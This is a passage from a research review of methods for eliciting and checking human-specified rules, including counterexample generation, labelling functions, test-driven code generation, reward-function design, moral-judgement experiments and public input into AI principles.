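In that method, the user still has to invent the counterexamples. Barnaby and colleagues say that inspecting a program and supplying more examples is laborious and error-prone. The system could instead generate the cases, so that the user only has to recognise which ones are wrong.

Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples*, built a tool of this kind for regular expressions. In one task, the user wants to match phone numbers that consist of digits, with an optional plus sign at the start. The tool proposes several expressions that fit the user's examples, and the user can ask for two kinds of additional case:

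- Familiar examples differ from the user's own examples by one character. If the user has entered "+91789", the tool might show the same number with a letter in place of the plus sign.
- Corner cases come from the finite automaton behind the proposed expression. The tool looks for strings that together use every connection between the automaton's states, which produces cases such as an empty string or a plus sign on its own.

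The tool shows how the proposed expression treats each case, so the user doesn't have to work it out. It groups the rejected strings by the reason for rejection and highlights the character responsible. If the user selects two expressions, it shows strings that only one of them accepts, such as a number with two plus signs.

Twelve computer science students each did one task with this tool and another with a simpler version, in which they had to invent their own counterexamples. In both versions they could mark parts of an expression to keep or ban, as in Peleg and colleagues' tool. They had 15 minutes for each task.

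| | Own counterexamples | Generated cases and marked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Found a correct expression | 4 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average number of rounds | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Average time | 12.5 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Confidence in the result, out of 7 | 3.5 | 7 |

Seven of the twelve participants used generated cases directly as counterexamples. Six complained that inventing good counterexamples took a long time with the simpler version. One participant experienced with regular expressions said there were often corner cases they had not foreseen.

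The study does not show how much of the improvement came from the generated cases, because the full tool had another new feature. Users could mark characters in their own examples as literal ("exactly this plus sign") or general ("any digit") to guide how the tool generalised. All twelve used this feature, and it was the one they liked most. Testing a version with only the generated cases would have separated the two effects.

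The generated cases can also miss errors that appear only in longer strings. Suppose phone numbers may have at most 15 digits, but the proposed expression sets no upper limit. Short strings can use every connection in its automaton, and the familiar examples are the same length as the user's own. The user might therefore never see a 16-digit number, and would then accept the incorrect expression with full confidence.

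Four participants found it hard to tell which examples to focus on, and five wanted a small, representative selection. PICK comes closer to providing one, because it shows only two strings at a time and chooses strings on which its candidate expressions disagree. But PICK can find a fault only if at least one candidate doesn't share that fault.

### Paying people to find errors

People can search for counterexamples even if they can't read the rule. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a system that pays online workers to find web pages that a classifier gets wrong. One classifier looked for hate speech, so that companies could keep their advertisements away from it.

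Random checks are a poor way to find the hate speech that such a classifier misses, because fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the classifier is right on 95% of pages with hate speech and 95% of pages without it, a reviewer would have to inspect about 20,000 pages to find one page of missed hate speech, and would also see about 1,000 false alarms.

The researchers had to revise the task several times:

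1. At first, workers submitted pages and earned up to 50 cents for each one that the classifier got wrong. Other people had to judge each page first, so the workers waited minutes or hours to find out whether they had succeeded.
2. The researchers then showed the classifier's answer immediately. Workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than missed hate speech. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.
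3. The researchers split the work into two tasks. One asked only for offensive pages that the classifier had passed as harmless, and the other only for harmless pages that it had flagged.
4. Finally, they made the payment larger when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer.

Splitting the task had the same effect as replacing an equivalence query with Angluin's subset and superset queries. Each question is limited to one kind of error, so people cannot keep supplying the kind that is easier to find.

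With the final design, 27% of the pages that workers submitted for hate speech revealed an error. By comparison, reviewers found errors in 9% of a sample of pages spread evenly across the classifier's confidence scores. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%.

These percentages don't measure effort, because workers could discard many pages before submitting one, whereas the reviewers' figure includes every page they inspected. The kind of error people found is stronger evidence for the method. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier had been completely confident that an offensive page was harmless. A system that requests labels only where it is uncertain would never have requested labels for those pages. The errors also seemed to form coherent groups, so one counterexample might lead to many others.

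*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public challenge that applied the same idea to photographs. It rewarded participants for finding images that then-current classifiers mislabelled.

Workers in these projects had to guess where a classifier might be weak. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) proposed guiding the search with an explanation of the model, an approach that *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* also describes. A program first learns readable rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions. Each worker then sees one rule and tries to contradict it. For instance, the rule "a page that contains a racial slur is hate speech" might lead a worker to look for dictionary entries and court reports.

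The rules only approximate the model, so the model may still be right about a page that contradicts a rule. The system has to run the model on the page to find out. Rules about flagged pages direct workers towards false alarms, while rules about pages that the model passes as harmless direct them towards missed hate speech. Workers can find both kinds of error by testing cases that fit the rule they are shown, much as people did with DAX and MED.

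### What a choice of examples reveals

A person who wants to be understood will choose examples with care, and a learner can use this. Most methods ignore it and treat a counterexample only as a case with a correct answer. In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023) tested a learner that takes this care into account. They call it pragmatic, after "pragmatics", the linguistic term for how listeners infer more than the literal meaning of words.

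Suppose there are only two candidate rules, "a string of 0s" and "any string of 0s and 1s", and the user can give either "00" or "01" as an example. The user gives "00". Both rules accept it, so an ordinary learner can only guess between them. The pragmatic learner works out how likely each rule would have made this choice:

- A user who means "a string of 0s" has to give "00", because the rule rejects "01".
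- A user who means "any string" could give either. An ordinary learner would identify this rule with certainty from "01", but only half the time from "00". The model assumes that users choose examples in proportion to these chances, so this user gives "00" one time in three.

If both rules were equally likely at the start, the probability that the rule is "a string of 0s" is now 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%.

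Thirty people, most of them graduate students, took part in the study. Each saw a target expression and typed examples until the computer guessed it or they gave up. The computer displayed its current guess after every change, so the participants were in effect answering equivalence queries. They worked with both the pragmatic learner and an ordinary one, which picked at random among the expressions that fitted the examples. Half of the participants could give only strings that the target accepts (positive examples), while the other half could also give strings that it rejects (negative examples).

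| Examples allowed | Pragmatic learner | Ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 57 of 60 tasks (95%) | 29 of 60 tasks (48%) |
| Positive and negative | 59 of 60 tasks (98%) | 58 of 60 tasks (97%) |

The paper's abstract gives the lowest figure as 51%, but its detailed results give 29 of 60 (48%). Across both groups, participants needed a median of two examples per task with the pragmatic learner and five with the ordinary one.

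Without negative examples, some wrong guesses are impossible to refute, so the large difference in the top row does not mean that people are bad at finding counterexamples. One target expression, for example, accepts only the string "00". Once the participant has entered it, they have no more positive examples to give, and the computer may still guess an expression that accepts every string. In 23% of the tasks with only positive examples, participants ran out of examples in this way and the ordinary learner still had not found the target. The number-triple task had the reverse problem, because the guess was too narrow and only a positive example outside it could show that it was wrong.

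When participants could give both positive and negative examples, they nearly always succeeded, even with the ordinary learner. People can therefore supply good counterexamples when they know the exact target and can see the current guess. They found negative examples more demanding, though. Ten of the 15 participants who could use them felt that the ordinary learner needed more of them, and one reported having to think much harder. The pragmatic learner helped this group mainly by needing fewer examples.

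The study doesn't show how often people would accept a wrong rule. Participants could compare the guess with the target expression on the screen, whereas an email user has no written version of the intended rule. The study also didn't compare choosing examples with labelling cases or choosing among rules. The candidate set contained only 350 expressions made from 0s and 1s, and Vaithilingam and colleagues say the calculations would currently be too slow for much larger sets.

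A pragmatic learner can also read too much into a user's choice of examples. If an email user gives three newsletters as examples of what to delete, the assistant may conclude that the rule covers only newsletters, because a user with a broader rule would probably have included something else. But the user may have picked the three emails at the top of the inbox.

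## Evidence from practical work: reviewing rules for data, tests and rewards

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave participants a rule and measured how well they communicated it. In practical work, reviewers have no correct rule to compare with, and there may be thousands of cases. Several studies have used realistic tasks like this, although some of the answers still came from simulations.

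### Flash Fill in use

Excel's Flash Fill, which appeared in 2013, applies the program it infers from the user's examples without asking anyone to approve it. Mayer and colleagues quote the textbook author John Walkenbach, who called Flash Fill a great concept that can also lead to "lots of bad data". He expected most results to be fine but warned that users might miss the exceptions unless they looked very carefully.

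Microsoft also tried this in a related tool, which extracts data from text files for users of its PowerShell command line. Expert users had complained that they could not see how the tool worked, so Microsoft added an option to display the program the tool had chosen. One expert replied, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

Comments like these show what can go wrong, but not how often. Errors that nobody notices produce no complaints, and people who type the data by hand make mistakes too. To find out whether reviewing the program helps, researchers need a record of the correct results and a comparison group that does the same tasks without the review, as in the FlashProg experiment.

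### Labelling functions

Some companies and research groups label large collections of data with many short rules, called labelling functions. Each function gives the same label to every case it applies to and no label to the rest. For example, a function might label every online post that contains the word "launch" as being about space. *Interactive Weak Supervision* (Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2020) reports that this function is correct about 70% of the time on a standard collection of posts.

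That would be poor for a complete rule, but a labelling function only has to contribute evidence. A program compares the functions' labels on the same cases, estimates how accurate each function is, and combines their labels into a probable label for each case. It then trains an ordinary classifier on these probable labels, and the classifier can also label cases that none of the functions cover.

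Experts usually write labelling functions themselves and struggle to think of good ones after the first few. Boecking and colleagues instead generated many candidates automatically and asked people to review them. For text, each candidate paired a word with a label, such as "waste" with a negative review. Reviewers judged whether the function would be right more often than chance, or answered "I don't know". They could see four extracts from texts containing the word, but were told to look at them only if necessary.

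This question is easier than an equivalence query because the reviewer doesn't have to search for exceptions. A wrong approval also does less harm, because it adds some bad labels that the other functions may outvote, and the questioning continues.

The system assumes that people are more likely to approve more accurate functions. In the experiments, it set the chance of approval equal to accuracy, so it assumed that a function with 80% accuracy had an 80% chance of approval. It also assumes that functions that label similar texts in similar ways are about equally accurate. If "awful" and "terrible" appear in many of the same reviews, approving a function based on one word raises the estimate for the function based on the other.

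The system chooses its next question based on how the organisation will use the functions. If the organisation may use only functions that a person has approved, the system asks about the one most likely to be approved. If it may also use functions that nobody has reviewed, the system asks about those whose estimates are uncertain and close to a 70% threshold, because those answers help most in deciding which functions to include.

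Accuracy is not the only thing that matters. Boecking and colleagues derive a simple score for a function with accuracy α that applies to a share l of all cases:

(2α − 1) × l

A function that is right 90% of the time but covers only 1% of cases scores 0.008. One that is right 70% of the time and covers 5% scores 0.02, so it contributes more.

Boecking and colleagues ran user experiments with nine people who had a background in computer science. The text tasks were to classify Amazon product reviews and IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They measured how reliably the final classifier ranked a positive review above a negative one, then counted how many labelled reviews an active learner needed to match it.

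| | Amazon reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to judge a function | 4.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Median time to label a review | 7.9 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Labels needed to match 200 judgements of functions | About 600 | More than 1,000 |
| Reviews that people mislabelled | About 2% | About 9% |

At the average speeds, which were slower than the medians, 200 judgements of functions would take about 28 minutes for Amazon and 20 minutes for films. The equivalent labels would take about 1 hour 43 minutes for Amazon and more than 6 hours 45 minutes for films. This comparison understates the advantage of judging functions, because the active learner received perfect labels from the dataset, while the people judging functions made some mistakes.

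The time advantage disappeared with photographs. Each function gave the same label to a group of similar images, and the reviewer looked at about eight central images and 15 others before deciding whether the group belonged together. This took 8.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds to label one image. People could still tell accurate functions from inaccurate ones.

The review tasks were also unusually well suited to rules. Boecking and colleagues chose text tasks that most English speakers could judge. A single word such as "masterpiece" reveals a lot about a film review, whereas few words would reveal as much about whether a contract is enforceable.

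### Combining rules and labels

Both kinds of question can be useful in the same project. *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024) compared them on six text datasets with a fixed budget of 100 questions. Its system, INTERVAL, first asks for the label of one text. It then proposes a rule that would give that text the same label, so the reviewer can judge the rule with an example in view.

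The F1 score measured performance. It rises when a classifier finds more of the cases in each category and raises fewer false alarms. With only a few labelled texts at the start, the average score was 68.0 out of 100.

| How the 100 questions were used | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Rules only (Boecking and colleagues' method) | 75.3 |
| Labels only (best method) | 76.1 |
| 50 rules and 50 labels (INTERVAL) | 82.8 |

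The two methods also differed in the rules they could propose. The rules-only method used single words, while INTERVAL could also propose rules based on a language model's summary of a text. For example, the model completes the sentence "Overall, the experience is ...", and a rule labels the review as negative if "terrible" is among the most likely answers. Such a rule can recognise a complaint that contains no obviously negative word. In a separate test without human review, rules from this richer family led to an average score of 77.5, compared with 64.6 for simple word rules. Better candidate rules therefore probably account for some of INTERVAL's advantage.

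Karamanolakis and colleagues also found that combining rule judgements with labels beat labels alone, even when judging a rule was counted as up to nine times as much work as labelling a text. That margin would cover rules that take longer to read, such as the photograph groups, which took about twice as long as single images. But a program, not a person, answered all the questions. It accepted a rule if the rule was right on a large enough share of the texts it covered, and a person would have to estimate that share.

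Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested *DALL*, a system that combines rules with labels for single texts, with human users. Users build rules from groups of phrases without writing code. For example, a rule can combine "not" with "agree with" to conclude that the writer of "I do not agree with Smith being president" opposes Smith. The system then picks out texts where the rules conflict, where no rule applies, or where a classifier is unsure. A language model suggests labels and new rules for these texts, and the user decides what to accept.

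The researchers randomly assigned 36 people with a background in computer science to four equal groups. One group labelled texts individually, one wrote labelling functions as code, and two used DALL. Their tasks were to label 370 restaurant reviews and then 10,000 short messages. DALL users achieved similar or better accuracy in substantially less time. Random assignment makes it unlikely that they were simply better at the task. But the study compared whole systems, so the improvement could have come from the rules, the choice of texts, the suggested labels or the easier interface.

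Language models can now write the labelling functions too. The method in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) gives a model some labelled sentences and asks for general rules with at most ten keywords or patterns each. In *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), GPT-4o wrote functions that covered more cases than the existing ones but were generally less precise. Karamanolakis and colleagues had found that precision mattered more than coverage for the final classifier on all six of their datasets. Rejecting imprecise rules may therefore be a good use of a reviewer's time, even when a model can produce as many rules as needed.

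### Criteria that change during grading

All of these methods assume that the person's idea of a correct answer stays the same. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that it often changes while people are answering. They built EvalGen, a tool for developers who need automatic checks on the output of a language model. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes criteria in English, such as a limit on length, and the developer edits, adds or deletes them.
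2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several possible checks. Some are short programs, and others are instructions for a language model that acts as a grader.
3. While this is happening, the developer grades some outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with the grades, and shows how well it agrees.

The developer therefore reviews the general rules directly, but chooses between different versions of each rule by labelling cases, as in DivDis.

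Nine developers with experience of language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes. The standard task was to check a model that extracted the names of well-known people and things from 100 tweets. Eight were pleased with how well the proposed criteria matched what they wanted. One said the suggestions helped with writer's block.

Once they began grading, several developers added criteria for errors they had not expected or reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require this of only most items. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they have to grade some outputs to work out what those criteria should be.

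Developers could also use the same words for different rules. All of them wanted to exclude hashtags, and EvalGen gave two of them the same check for the "#" character. One would accept the model extracting "Nike" from "#Nike" without the symbol. The other didn't want "Nike" extracted at all, so the check was wrong for that developer. Both could have approved the criterion "no hashtags" without noticing the difference.

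Criteria drift is a problem for a learner that permanently eliminates candidate rules. If a developer rejects an output because one of its three items is not a proper noun, the learner eliminates the rule "most items must be proper nouns", which the developer may later prefer. One participant made the problem worse by giving bad grades to outputs they thought were acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A learner should therefore let people revise their answers, as PICK does.

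The developers disagreed about how well the final checks matched their grades, giving ratings from 1 to 6 on a 7-point scale, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with an automatic tool, SPADE, using outputs they had graded themselves. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Each set rejected 39% of the good descriptions. On 84 summaries of medical conversations, each tool caught only a third of the bad outputs and rejected 10% of the good ones, but EvalGen used fewer checks.

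The study with developers had no comparison group, so it can't show whether grading made their criteria better. A developer who relaxed "all" to "most" might have discovered what they really wanted, or might have lowered their standards to suit the model. Most of the developers were also working on a task the researchers had chosen, and might have had firmer criteria for their own products. A controlled study could have one group write criteria before seeing any outputs and another write them after grading, then ask the eventual users which set of checks works better on new outputs.

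*Prompting in the Dark* (2025) studied a related task, in which people wrote instructions for a language model to label tweets and revised them after seeing the results, with no correct labels to check against. The researchers chose this task partly because people's understanding of the data and their labelling goals change as they work. Users who prefer the new labels therefore can't easily tell whether the instructions have improved or their goal has changed. The same might happen to people who vote on principles for AI behaviour before seeing how the principles apply.

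### Approving tests for generated code

Programmers face a similar choice when an AI assistant offers several versions of a function. They can read the programs or first decide what the function should do in a few specific cases. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) compared these approaches in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, using a system called TiCoder.

TiCoder has a language model write both candidate programs and tests. It runs every program on every test and asks the user about the test that divides the programs most evenly. For example, if a function should accept two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, TiCoder might ask whether it should also accept "aa_bb_cc". If the user says no, TiCoder removes every program that accepts it. Each answer therefore labels one case.

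Fifteen programmers each did three tasks, using a different version of the assistant for each. Every task had five candidate programs, only one of them correct. In the control version, participants saw all five at once. In the other two versions, they first answered questions about two tests, either by approving or rejecting a stated result or by supplying the result themselves. Correct answers left three or four programs to choose from.

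| | All five programs at once | Approve or reject tests first | Supply test results first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental workload, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant for approving tests (p = 0.001) but not for supplying results. The differences in time were not significant. Both groups that answered questions about tests reported a significantly lower workload than the control group.

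Approving a result may be easier than supplying it, as one question about a function illustrates. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from zero. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw this answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if the assistant had suggested it. However, participants rejected both of the wrong results it proposed in another task, so they were not simply approving everything.

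These results agree with the later PICK studies, in which people did better when they judged cases than when they chose from a list of rules. TiCoder's participants still had to choose a program at the end, but they had fewer to read and had two worked examples. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two benefits. The researchers also selected tests that would remove one or two wrong programs, and an assistant in everyday use might not find tests as useful as these.

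A wrong answer about a test removes every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let users skip a question. Their larger simulations could not measure this risk because a reference program supplied the answers. On one set of programming problems, a single approval or rejection raised the share that GPT-4 solved at its first suggestion from 67.1% to 81.6%. Supplying the correct result when a test was wrong raised the share to 84.8%. Supplying results therefore worked better when the answers were perfect, but the programmers scored higher when they only had to approve or reject.

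### Choosing among reward functions

A reward function gives a score to each outcome, and an AI agent chooses the behaviour that should earn the highest total. Designers often adjust the function until the agent behaves well in a training environment, but this doesn't show how the agent will behave elsewhere.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an assistant that buys plane tickets. The designer would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. At first the reward function depends only on the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight instead of a $7 nonstop one. The designer adds a penalty for stopovers, the assistant picks the right flight, and the work seems finished. But the reward function still has no penalty for overnight flights, so the assistant later buys a cheap overnight ticket that the designer doesn't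 want.

The proposed method would ask the designer to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would pick the $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. The designer chooses the second, because avoiding the overnight flight is worth more to them than $2. Neither reward function is the one the designer wants, since neither picks the $7 flight. As with the halving algorithm, the system can learn from proposals that are unlikely to be right.

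The system allows for mistakes by assuming that the designer chooses option w with a probability proportional to

exp(β × V(w)),

where V(w) is the true value of the behaviour that the option would produce, and β measures how reliably the designer picks the better one. With β = 0.5, the designer picks the better of two options 62% of the time if their values differ by one point, and 88% of the time if they differ by four. After each answer, the system updates the probability of every possible reward function. It then looks for a question whose answer it can't predict but the designer is likely to know.

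Mindermann and colleagues tested this on choosing flights with 20 features and on moving around a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. After as few as five questions, choosing from small sets of random reward functions led to better behaviour in new environments than choosing from the complete list. A choice from the complete list mainly shows which behaviour is best in training, while choices from small sets can also show how the designer ranks the alternatives. Choosing the questions carefully worked much better than choosing them at random.

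Every answer came from a simulated designer that followed the formula above, and the system knew the correct value of β, so its model of the designer was exactly right. Larger sets of options worked better early on, but Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that it was unrealistic to assume people would choose as accurately from a long list as from a short one. They left studies with real designers to future work.

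*Active Inverse Reward Design* proposed two ways to make the questions easier. The designer could look at the behaviour that each reward function produces instead of comparing the numbers, or the system could fix most of the reward function and let the designer adjust one to three weights, for example with a slider for overnight flights. Adjusting even one weight at a time was effective in the simulations. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), used only choices between complete reward functions, because the adjustable version created performance problems.

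Both kinds of question depend on what the training environment contains. If none of the available flights were overnight, changing the penalty for overnight flights would not change the assistant's choice. The designer's answers would then never reveal their preference about overnight flights, however many reward functions they compared.

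## Surveys and experiments on endorsing principles and judging cases

In most of the earlier experiments, researchers could count errors because they knew which rule was correct. They cannot do this when they study what people value. Someone may endorse a principle but reject what it requires in a particular case, and researchers have no known correct answer to tell them whether the principle or the judgment about the case should change.

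### Abstract questions and concrete cases

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can be morally responsible if determinism is true, meaning that earlier events make every later event, including every human decision, inevitable. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, put this question to students at the University of Utah in abstract and concrete forms. All the students read about Universe A, where determinism is true, and Universe B, where it is true of almost everything except human decisions. More than 90% thought our own universe was more like Universe B. The researchers then randomly assigned students to different questions about Universe A:

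| Question about Universe A | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Is it "possible for a person to be fully morally responsible for their actions"? | 14% |
| Bill burns down his house to kill his wife and three children, so that he can be with his secretary. Is he fully morally responsible? | 72% |
| Bill stabs his wife and children to death for the same reason. Is it possible that he is fully morally responsible? | 50% |

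If Bill is fully responsible, then a person in Universe A can be fully responsible, so "no" to the general question contradicts "yes" to either story. If every student had answered both the general question and the longer story, without trying to be consistent, at least 58% would have contradicted themselves (86% + 72% − 100%). For the shorter story, whose wording is closer to the general question, the minimum is 36%.

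Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger at Bill had influenced the answers. In another experiment, they asked only about a particular man who had either raped a stranger or cheated on his taxes. In Universe A, a clear majority said the rapist could be fully responsible, but most people said the tax cheat could not. In Universe B, most people said either man could be. Both crimes were concrete, so concreteness alone does not explain the difference. Nichols and Knobe tentatively conclude that people's underlying principle rules out responsibility in Universe A, and that strong emotions stop them from applying it.

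Other evidence supports the opposite conclusion. In earlier studies by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, 60% to 85% of people held someone responsible in a deterministic world. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* notes that this result also held for neutral acts such as jogging, which are unlikely to make anyone angry. In 2014, Dylan Murray and Nahmias argued that the abstract answers are the mistaken ones, because many people misread determinism to mean that a person's decisions make no difference. If so, the students who rejected responsibility had misunderstood the universe the researchers described.

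### Defending the opposite principle

A person's approval of a principle may also be less stable than it looks. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can still be permissible. The others rated current issues in Sweden, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

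The researchers had glued a slip of paper over some of the statements on the first page. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed a new version underneath. Someone who had agreed that email surveillance should be "forbidden" now seemed to have agreed that it should be "permitted". The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now meant the opposite. The experimenter repeated each apparent opinion back to them to avoid misunderstandings.

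| | General principles | Current issues |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the reversal immediately | 33.8% | 48.6% |
| Said afterwards that something had seemed wrong | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Did not notice | 55.6% | 50.0% |

69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions about a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but participants still missed nearly a third of the reversals of statements they had rated 1 or 9. People who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice than others.

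Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on it, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. When the experimenter secretly handed them the other face, they failed to notice at the time in 87% of cases. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) add in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people may come to prefer the option they originally rejected.

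The study suggests that if an assistant learning rules from a user records an answer wrongly, reads the opposite principle back and asks "Is this what you want?", the user may well agree. Asking for an explanation may not reveal the mistake, because participants gave coherent reasons for the reversed views. The study is weaker evidence about how people approve new rules. Participants had good reason to trust that the page showed their own answers, whereas someone reviewing a new proposal might read it more critically.

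The study by Hall and colleagues also provides little support for asking about concrete issues instead of principles. Politically active people noticed reversals of current issues more often than reversals of principles, but otherwise it found no reliable difference. However, a statement about email surveillance still describes a general policy, and a question about one suspect's emails might have produced a different result.

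### Public votes on principles for AI

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges possible responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution, and learns from those judgements. The AI company Anthropic, which developed the method, originally wrote the principles itself. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to let members of the public choose them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

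1. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative of the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.
2. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, using a website called Polis. They could answer "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure". After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own.
3. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that a constitution could not put into effect, 275 remained.
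4. The researchers selected the statements with the broadest support, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

To measure support, a program divided participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. It then multiplied the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree with a statement:

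consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723. One with 98% and 50% scores only 0.49, even if the first group is much larger and most participants agree. The formula therefore prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. The median score was 0.70, so most statements had fairly broad support. The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would have 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

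The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored about the same on language and mathematics tests, and raters found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it gave evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

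These differences suggest that the choice of principles affected the model, but the researchers didn't directly measure how well it followed each one. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this. The participants also voted on each statement separately, so they never decided what the model should do when two of their principles conflict. Nearly everyone can support both "be helpful" and "avoid harm" without deciding whether the model should help when doing so might cause harm.

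### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that statements with broad support are often too vague to guide a model. They cite "The AI should always do the right thing" from the Polis vote. People who agree with it may have completely different behaviour in mind. They developed an alternative called a moral graph and tested it with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation.

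Each participant began with one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what matters when answering, and asked about their own choices if they replied with a slogan. It then wrote a "values card" listing what the participant would pay attention to. With one card, the model might look for ways to help the girl make her own choice, and with another, it might look for people in her life with more experience. Participants could edit their card until they were satisfied, and 97% completed one.

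The participants then read three short stories, each about a person who moved from one value to another in a given situation, and said whether the person had become wiser. If most voters agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values for that situation. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the leading values. A value ranks higher if arrows lead to it from highly ranked values, so it can gain support from people who never compared it with the original value.

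Afterwards, 89% of participants said that their own value had a fair position in the graph, including people whose value had not ranked highest. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis votes for comparison, and participants rated the moral graph higher on every relevant question about the process. Women who had considered an abortion named one value most often, and that value rose in the ranking as more people took part, although nobody had given these women extra weight.

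Participants may have agreed partly because of how the researchers posed the question. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of value look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants. A fairer test would also show some people a story with the opposite change. If readers approved of both changes, the arrow would be weak evidence of which value people consider wiser.

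The team also tested whether the cards applied beyond the requests that had inspired them. Participants selected cards from other requests about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). This may mean that the values generalise well, or that the cards sound appealing in almost any situation. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so its effect on a model's behaviour was unknown.

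### Starting from cases

Other projects ask people about specific situations and derive the principles later, or do without them. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose building a collection of cases that an AI system could use as precedents. They tested parts of the process on legal advice by collecting 33 questions, many from an online forum, and asking 20 legal experts what would affect which kind of answer was right. For a question from the owner of a mobile game company, the experts wanted to know whether children played the games and whether advertisers collected data.

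GPT-4 then wrote variations that differed in one of these respects. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately, and in a third they share it with the company. Under the proposal, members of the public would rate several kinds of response to each version, such as refusing, giving general advice or asking a follow-up question. If the ratings differ between two versions, the detail that changed probably matters and may belong in a principle.

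*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar idea with students in two university courses, who had to write rules for using generative AI in their coursework. The students described specific uses of AI, voted on whether to allow them, and discussed the results. They then proposed or revised rules to match. If students agree about a case but disagree about a rule, they probably need to reword the rule, but rewording will not help if they disagree about the case itself.

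The students reached greater consensus and supported their rules more strongly than students whose version lacked this help with cases. The courses adopted the rules after instructors and students refined them. The study is good evidence that cases help a group agree, but the people who rated the rules had also written them. To find out whether the rules work better, researchers could ask a later class to apply them to new cases.

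OpenAI collected judgements about cases on a larger scale for *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of several sensitive requests and explained their rankings. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement was over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

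Researchers and a language model then suggested changes to the rules that might explain the disagreements, and OpenAI adopted some of these changes. OpenAI did not show the suggestions to the participants, so nobody knows whether the participants would have approved them. This matters because several principles can explain the same preference.

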